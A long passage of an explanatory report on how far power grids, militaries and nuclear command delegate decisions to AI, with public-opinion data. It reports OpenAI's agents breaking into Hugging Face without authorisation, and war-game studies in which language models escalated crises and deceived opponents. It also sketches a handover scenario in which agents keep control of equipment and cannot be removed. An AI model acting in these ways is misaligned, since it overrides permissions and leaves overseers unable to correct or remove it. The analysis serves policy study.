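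*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition with more than 300 participants. Each agent ran a grid for simulated weeks in five-minute steps, with more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. In one part, an opponent kept disconnecting busy lines. A week ended early if any customer lost power. Doing nothing scored 0, and finishing the week scored at least 80. The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged about 59 against the opponent and 51 in a second part that varied the amount of renewable energy. Its agents did much better than doing nothing, but with those averages they must have failed to finish some weeks.

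Agents have improved since then. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) built an agent for the small grid from 2019 that simulates several moves ahead, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. On average, it kept the grid running for 98.43% of a test equivalent to 28 days, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. The best reward they tried was the simplest, which depended only on whether the grid survived. But they concluded that a reliable system needed engineers' rules as well as reinforcement learning. Programs based on such rules had finished in the top three in several of the competitions.

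Some runs ended in a blackout despite the 98% average. The test was deliberately difficult, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the agent would fail in ordinary conditions. The simulated grid had only 14 substations, while a real one has thousands of connection points.

The information the agent sees is a bigger concern. Zetto and colleagues found that agents learned fastest when they could see only how heavily each line was loaded. Adding other data, including voltage, made learning slower and less consistent. But the Iberian blackout was a voltage failure, and lightly loaded lines helped to cause it. An agent trained this way could have treated the grid as safe while the voltage was rising. Line loading is a good proxy objective on most days, and the agent would learn that it can fail only if the simulation included an unprecedented kind of blackout.

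### What AI does on real grids

The most common uses leave the decision to a person. Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, uses AI and satellite images to forecast solar power for Britain's grid operator. In 2025 PJM and Google announced a project to speed up connection studies, which work out whether the grid can safely take a new power station. California's grid operator planned to try generative AI for reading reports about out-of-service equipment. Mistakes in these jobs could be expensive, but staff have time to catch many of them.

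Batteries are different because their owners make money by reacting quickly. Tesla's Autobidder software forecasts electricity prices, submits bids and decides when large batteries should charge or discharge, including at Hornsdale in South Australia. The owner sets the strategy and limits but doesn't approve each trade. Those decisions have been delegated to Autobidder, which is arguably an AI agent, though a very narrow one.

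Households also delegate control over energy. Some customers of the British supplier Octopus Energy say when they need their electric car and how much charge they want, and software chooses when to charge it. If the same software controls very many cars, a failure could cause the grid a much bigger problem than one driver's empty battery. If a faulty update stopped a million chargers using 7 kilowatts each, the grid would suddenly lose 7,000 MW of demand, nearly twice what PJM lost in July 2026, and that would be hard to manage.

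Grid control rooms may also come to delegate control to AI agents. Marot and colleagues expected their agents to become advisers to human operators, and compared them to Google's system for cooling its data centres. That system began as an adviser, but by 2018 Google had let it control the cooling directly, within fixed safety limits and with staff able to switch it off. Control of a cooling system is much easier to take back than control of a national grid, but Google moved from advice to control in only about two years.

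Competition gives grid operators less reason to take that step. An operator usually has a regional monopoly, so a rival with faster software can't take its customers. Battery owners and electricity suppliers do compete, which helps explain why they have delegated more. The main pressure on grid operators is that solar panels, batteries and data centres make the grid change faster than people can follow.

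### Who sets the limits?

In 2003 North American utilities could break reliability standards without being fined. The task force that investigated that year's blackout made compulsory standards its most important recommendation, and Congress adopted it in 2005. Utilities in the United States now risk fines of more than $1 million a day. Operators in the main control rooms must pass an exam and keep up their training. Utilities must also protect important control systems behind a secure boundary, so a chatbot on an office computer should not be able to reach the controls for a circuit breaker.

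These are strong limits compared with those on an ordinary business, but a certified operator could still accept everything an AI system recommends. The rules also don't cover some of the equipment that now matters most. PJM notes that data centres are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards. In July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, a US regulator ordered NERC to draft the first standards for data centres by the end of the year. Rules on how well data centres must tolerate voltage changes are not due until 2027, three years after the first large incident in Virginia.

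Guidance on AI itself is more recent. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) came from the US cybersecurity agency, other US agencies, and partners in Australia and five more allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, from a dam's gates to a substation's switches. The guidance advises utilities to:

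- limit AI's direct control of equipment when no human is in the loop;
- keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control;
- send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network;
- require suppliers to reveal any AI in their products and let the utility disable it.

It also says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". According to CISA, utilities typically use these models in their business networks and use simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. Some local controllers already run small models that help balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

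The guidance is sensible but voluntary, and it asks utilities to limit direct control by AI without prohibiting it. People can't review actions that must happen within a second, so the useful protection for those tasks is a limit that the AI can't change, such as a cap on how fast a battery can discharge. CISA recommends such safety thresholds and warns that a problem can grow before operators notice it.

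### Attacks don't need delegation

A very capable AI could threaten a grid even if the grid's owners refused to use AI, because it could break in and take control that nobody had delegated to it. In December 2015, hackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, also without having been given control of its systems.

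For the gradual handover scenario, evidence that AI can hack a power company supports the claim about capability but doesn't show how much control has been delegated. The reverse mistake is to take an ordinary software failure for an attack. The Register (2004) reports that investigators of the 2003 blackout looked specifically for a cyberattack and found an ordinary software failure.

The two dangers can still make each other worse. Connecting an AI agent to a utility's control equipment gives attackers another way in, and an attacker who takes over the agent also gets its permissions. Delegation could also slow recovery. Ukrainian staff restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand, a method that requires manual breakers and people who know how to use them.

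### Could a blackout be permanent?

Restarting a grid is difficult because most large power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and controls. Operators begin with "black start" stations, often hydroelectric plants or small gas turbines, which can start without outside power. These supply power along a line to a larger station so that it can start. Staff then reconnect customers in small groups to keep supply and demand balanced, and gradually join the separate areas.

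Spain and Portugal had help from France and Morocco, which could send power across the border, and ENTSO-E found no disturbance in the rest of Europe's grid. A blackout across the whole continent would be harder to fix. The backup stations reserved for restarting a grid might also fail from the same cause as the blackout. During a severe freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid came within about five minutes of complete collapse, and the cold had also disrupted several of its backup stations.

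Damaged equipment could extend a blackout from days to months. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers usually build them to order, and delivery can take two years or more. Losing many at once could leave some regions with very little power for a long time. But relays normally disconnect equipment before it suffers serious damage. These disconnections helped spread the 2003 blackout, but left most of the machinery ready to restart.

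An agent that could change relay settings would therefore be much more dangerous than one that could only switch lines. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that commands alone can destroy machinery by wrecking a diesel generator, which they repeatedly disconnected and then reconnected out of step with the grid. A cheap protection against this would be to keep some relays whose settings only a person on site can change.

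A blackout lasting months could still kill a very large number of people. Water companies need electricity for pumps and treatment, and shops need it for refrigeration and payments. Mobile phone masts often have only a few hours of battery power. Hospitals have generators but need fuel deliveries to keep them running. The engineers repairing the grid also need food, water and working phones.

Even that would probably not be permanent. People built the first power grids without a grid to rely on, and the survivors could start again with small local networks around dams, solar panels and repaired power stations. The loss would be permanent only if something kept stopping them, such as agents that still controlled the equipment and could not be removed, or armed machines that kept engineers away.

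## How far have weapons decisions been delegated?

Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval. Some drones in Ukraine now finish an attack on their own, and American officers use software that suggests targets. No government has said it lets AI decide to use nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union automated part of that decision in the 1980s.

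### Which decision?

An army can delegate one decision about using a weapon and keep the others, so calling a weapon "autonomous" means little without saying which decisions it makes. Suppose a government has decided to fight a war and one of its brigades is being shelled. To destroy the enemy artillery, somebody has to find the guns in hours of drone video, recommend which ones are worth attacking, choose one and fire at it.

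| Decision | How far armies have delegated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Widely, with people checking many of the results | Software that looks for vehicles in drone video |
| Recommending targets | Increasingly | The US military's Maven system |
| Choosing among targets | In missile defence and apparently in some experimental drones | Guns that protect warships |
| Firing or completing the attack | In missile defence and in drones that lose contact with their pilots | Drones that follow a target the pilot marked |
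| Going to war or using nuclear weapons | No government has openly delegated this | Warning systems and AI advice can still influence leaders |

Delegation has gone furthest in missile defence. A supersonic missile flying just above the sea at 900 metres a second might come over a ship's horizon about 27 kilometres away, and would hit the ship 30 seconds later. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships can search with its own radar, classify an object as a threat, and fire. Sailors decide when to switch this mode on and can switch it off again. The Patriot missile system, which defends troops and cities, also has an automatic mode.

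These weapons are mostly ordinary automation that follows fixed rules about speed and direction. Such rules can identify a threat to a warship because few harmless objects fly straight at one at 900 metres a second. The use of these weapons shows that armed forces will remove human approval when it takes too long, but not that they would do so in a crowded city, where it is much harder to tell who is a threat.

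### Software that suggests targets

Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one screen and marks possible targets. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven aimed to do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Israel's Lavender software marked people as suspected militants.

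The United States also used Anthropic's AI for targeting in its 2026 war with Iran, according to the Washington Post. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* relays the newspaper's finding that the AI helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* cites the same finding but says AI was used to "detect and destroy" the targets, a much bigger claim.

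A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. Many teams could have worked at once, and planners often prepare target lists long before a war.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the document envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"). The document also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

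A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The doctrine's new chapter is consistent with this because it describes the future, but it suggests the official's assurance may not last.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Pilots have steered most attack drones in Ukraine by video feed. With terminal autonomy, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and a small onboard computer steers the drone toward it for the last part of the flight. The pilot chooses the target but may be unable to cancel the attack if the signal drops. Both sides use such drones, and in 2025 the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year.

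A further step is to let the drone look for its own target. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes Russia's V2U, which can navigate without GPS by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence says the drone can also select targets. According to 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*, Ukrainian authorities say Russia has been testing autonomous drones around the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine is developing similar technology.

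One of these Russian drones appears to have killed three civilians. It exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and the New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had chosen its final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings. Operators sent the drone towards the station, and a system reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks took over near the end of the flight. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached its target.

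In the drone, investigators found an Nvidia computer, which costs several hundred dollars, but no antenna for communicating with an operator. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computer. The investigators also said the computer held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of objects to attack. The lack of an antenna and the computer's contents are fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end.

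It is weaker evidence about what the drone decided. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, and later news reports repeat the Times article without independently confirming it. Those reports also disagree about the operators' instructions. The Insider says the operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, which would have left it to choose only which part of the station to hit. International Business Times says they sent it to the general area, where the drone would have had to choose what to attack.

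The title of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) probably overstates the drone's autonomy. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians. But Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports her view that such technology is not fully autonomous at every stage. An autonomous weapon may also have killed someone before this. UN experts reported in 2021 that drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but they didn't establish whether the drones had acted alone or killed anyone.

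For the gradual handover scenario, software that directs thousands of drones would be more worrying than a drone that destroys itself after one flight. The single-use drone can't prevent anyone from replacing it, but an army could come to depend on the software.

### Why do armies delegate?

Jamming is the most immediate reason to give drones autonomy. A pilot who loses the video feed 300 metres from a tank will probably miss, but a drone with terminal autonomy can steer itself the rest of the way. Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that is roughly right, an army that refuses this technology needs several times as many drones to do the same damage.

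Armies can counter jamming without autonomy, though. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block. The pilot can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it can't replace autonomy everywhere.

Pilots are also scarce. Suppose a unit has 20 pilots and each flight takes 20 minutes, so they can fly 60 drones an hour. If they need only two minutes to launch a drone and mark its target, they can send 600 an hour, but with a tenth as much human attention on each attack.

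These advantages are real and immediate, so the version of the two-rival game in which falling behind threatens survival is plausible here. They are strongest against missiles, drones and tanks near the front line. They give an army much less reason to let AI choose targets in a war it has months to plan.

### What American rules allow

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

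The directive therefore lets a weapon fire without approval if people exercised enough judgment earlier, for example when they chose where and when to switch it on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that nobody has clearly defined how much judgment is enough.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the rules within 90 days and a review every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says earlier administrations slowed AI adoption through "undue bureaucracy". It also tells agencies to make their AI reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The update could therefore loosen the rules, clarify them, or do both. RTVI reports that the Pentagon had not published the update by the end of September,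 several weeks after the deadline.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and return it to manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. These requirements come close to defining effective control. But in the same proposal the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would have to test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Congress had still not settled the defence bill that contains these rules in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

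The Pentagon is building an organisation to use autonomous weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will create its own part of it. Two months after the proposal, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command could develop better training and safeguards, but it would also give many officers a career interest in giving weapons more autonomy.

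### Can a supplier refuse?

Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its AI. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, although he thought the weapons might eventually prove important for defence. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use but didn't think a supplier should decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

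On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and American forces reportedly still used Anthropic's AI. Trump's order had given the Pentagon six months to stop using it, which suggests that the military could not easily replace the AI even when the president told it to.

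The June memorandum applies the government's position to other suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant temporary exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

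This weakens one possible check on delegation. But a general might reasonably feel he lacked effective control over a weapon that its manufacturer could switch off during a battle. Preventing manufacturers from doing this keeps control with the government, and much then depends on the government's own limits.

### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members generally decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the 2021 review conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations because Russia, the United States and others opposed them.

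In early September 2026, diplomats met to work on a draft text. On the last day, American and Russian delegates removed requirements for autonomous weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", according to the Washington Post's sources. They also removed a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before an attack. The draft was not binding, but the removals are evidence that the strongest armies are not eager to limit themselves.

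The next review conference, in November, produced a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

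Countries that want a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise them and reduce their spread. It would do less to limit competition between the largest armies, on which the handover scenario mostly depends.

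### What happens in war games?

The influential paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how language models behave when they command countries in a simulated crisis. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The games began with one of three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular crisis. The researchers tested five models and ran each model ten times in each scenario.

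The researchers gave each action an escalation score. Threatening gestures scored 4 points, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In games that began without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare and came most often from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which would not be a sensible choice for military command.

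Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs. The taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain them, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats more often by retaliating than by complying. None gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, so better reasoning evidently doesn't make a model more willing to back down.

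*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of nuclear decisions, including arms control and whether to spread or limit nuclear weapons. This is useful because crisis games alone give a model few chances to show whether it would have prevented the crisis.

Some of the escalation may come from the games themselves. A model's training data covers nuclear crises mainly through history, strategy books and fiction, so it may treat the exercise as a story in which something dramatic should happen. A simulated nuclear strike also kills nobody, and the model doesn't have the advisers, allies and citizens that a real leader would have to worry about. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often an AI commander would start a nuclear war.

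Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave language models the same task. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed on many individual actions. The models' choices also changed little when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so the models were poor substitutes for particular people.

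If leaders use AI as an adviser, its inconsistency may matter more than its aggression. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models that wrote their recommendations in their own words. All five gave substantially different advice when the researchers repeated a question. Rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the models' ordinary randomness did. An officer who asks only once would see a confident recommendation and might not learn that a second answer would have been different.

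### Would anyone give AI control of nuclear weapons?

Sceptics can point to official promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. The Biden-Xi agreement has no inspections or penalties, and it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

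The Senate committee's proposal would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from choosing targets for those weapons.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, comes closest to being a counterexample. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still contact the military leadership. If it detected explosions and could not make contact, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

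Perimeter was meant to give Soviet leaders time to find out whether a warning of attack was real. Leaders who feared that a first strike would kill them had a reason to launch as soon as they saw a warning, but they could wait if they knew that retaliation would happen anyway. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, said its designers had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The Soviet Union delegated much of the process under extreme pressure but kept people at the last step.

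In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence analysts, argued that shorter warning times meant the United States should consider an automated nuclear response system based on AI. Their proposal drew a lot of criticism, and there is no public evidence that the government adopted it. Still, it shows that some people would consider delegating launch decisions to AI. Nuclear states seem to have good reasons not to do this, and so far they seem to have kept people in charge of launches.

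AI could influence a nuclear decision without any authority to launch. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, so a president might have ten minutes or less to respond. If an AI system rated an attack 96% likely and ranked the president's options, the president would still nominally make the decision but would have almost no time to check the estimate.

Stanislav Petrov faced a simpler version of this problem on 26 September 1983, when he was on duty at a Soviet early warning centre and a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the system, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Ground radar later found no missiles, and investigators concluded that the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

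Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he was right to consider how unlikely an attack was in the first place. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. A system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001)/(0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01.

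About 99 in 100 alarms would be false, even though the system almost never misses an attack. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000 a day, the same alarm would be real about half the time. These figures are invented, but they show why someone has to judge the political situation as well as the sensor data. AI would have trouble learning that judgment from experience because there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

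AI could still make early warning safer. A better model might have recognised the sunlight on clouds in 1983, and fewer false alarms would mean fewer chances of a mistaken launch. But much depends on whether the people who receive a warning can check it independently. In 1983 the radar was separate from the satellites. If one model had interpreted data from both, it could have misread both in the same way, and an officer in Petrov's position would have seen two systems that seemed to agree.

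## Would public distrust stop the handover?

Nuclear states seem to have kept people in charge of launches, and sceptics of the handover scenario expect the public to demand something similar wherever a mistake could be disastrous. Most people already worry about AI, and they object most to machines that kill without anyone's approval. They can also punish or obstruct delegation to AI. Customers can leave a bank, voters can remove a government, juries can award damages, and engineers can refuse to build a system. Executives and ministers know this, so distrust might restrain them before anyone protests.

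If the sceptics are right, competition could even help them, because a bank that replaced its clerks might lose nervous customers to one that didn't. In the two-rival game, distrust would raise L, the private cost of delegating.

### What do people tell pollsters?

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 50% in 2025, and almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Ipsos (2026) found a similar pattern across 32 countries, with a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since.

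Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), 55% had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI. That trust could weaken public opposition to a handover, since people who think the government has AI under control have less reason to resist it themselves.

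Opposition to autonomous weapons looks much stronger. In March 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked 2,200 people whether US policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI system can kill a target. About 73% said it definitely or probably should. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a one-day survey of 1,976 American adults in February 2026, in which 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted to research them without deploying them.

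Neither question about human approval mentioned that requiring it might put a country at a disadvantage in a war. A 2025 Gallup survey came closer to the choice a government would face. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. An American president could already cite Russia's reported drone tests to argue that another country went first.

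*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. An attacking weapon would probably have scored lower.

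They also expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less willing to let armies use it, but those people were slightly more willing. One possible explanation is that people who see AI as powerful and dangerous don't want only their enemies to have it. The survey couldn't test this, but if it is true, it is a serious problem for the sceptics, because more fear could then lead to more delegation.

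### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

The clearest comparison shows little change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. But people could become much more afraid of rogue agents without expecting them to affect their daily lives, so this question may have missed a real change.

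In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But it had been 40% in 2023, and it is unclear whether the incidents contributed to the rise.

Many people were worried about AI by the autumn. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. A politician could respond to the larger group by punishing criminals who use AI, without limiting what banks or armies delegate to AI agents.

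Most people also don't want to stop AI development. In a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted it to slow down, but most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Doing both would be hard without an agreement that slowed China too. A Public First poll for Politico that month found that between 45% and 51% of people in each of six Western countries wanted to pause work on more powerful AI. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

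### Do people avoid what they distrust?

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, so distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. In a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, more than half were unwilling to trust AI (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), but 66% used it regularly (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 2025). These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 16% must have used AI regularly while being unwilling to trust it.

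Using chatbots is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it looks. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day is taking advice, and could still vote to keep AI out of missile systems. She benefits from using the chatbot, and stopping would have almost no effect on how dangerous AI is. But convenience could also lead people to delegate decisions to AI. The investors who let agents choose their shares presumably also knew that AI makes mistakes.

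In experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts that affected their pay, such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that people might reject an AI agent after a few visible errors even if the clerks it replaced made more.

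*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found the opposite preference. Participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice. They shifted their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate.

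These findings can be reconciled, because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it fail, while Logg's had seen no failures. The task matters too. Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal attention. Customers might therefore accept an agent that screens payments for fraud but dislike one that decides their mortgage applications. Gallup found that Americans were less likely than in 2023 to say AI gives worse financial advice than people do, but only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

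More worryingly, a later experiment by Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They didn't seem to care much how large an adjustment they could make. If the public reacts the same way, an institution could satisfy it with a veto button that staff almost never press. The 79% who want a human to make the final decision might accept an officer who approves each recommendation in a few seconds and so has nominal authority but not effective control.

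### How could distrust reach a decision?

People can punish a decision only if they know about it and have some power over whoever made it. The bank's customers can't tell whether a clerk or an AI agent released their wages. The table shows who could object to delegation in each of the three domains.

| Who objects | Trading firm | Grid operator | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Large clients can leave; small savers rarely know how a firm trades | Cannot choose another grid, but can refuse to let software charge their cars | Has no customers |
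| Voters | Can demand tighter regulation | Can press regulators and oppose new buildings | Can change the government, but it may keep the weapons secret |
| Courts and juries | Can award damages after a loss | Can award damages, within legal limits on what utilities owe | Rarely hear claims about combat |
| Employees | Can refuse, but the firm can often replace them | Have scarce skills | Soldiers must obey lawful orders; suppliers' engineers can refuse |

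Voters have had some success when they could see what they opposed. Gold (2026), in *Humankind Is Already Losing Control Of AI. We Need A Plan*, reports a Gallup poll from May in which 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. State leaders in New York and Pennsylvania have since promoted executive action to curb data centres. But people may oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their size and electricity use. When a grid operator lets software switch its power lines, the public has nothing visible to object to.

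Military uses are even harder to see. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran, though newspapers had covered it for months. Morning Consult found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic while it was going on. Voters who tell pollsters they strongly object to autonomous weapons may therefore never connect that opinion with a particular programme or politician.

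Even well-informed officials may not act on their fears. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. If serving officials share this view, they could oppose delegation, or they could accept the risk because they think losing to China would be worse.

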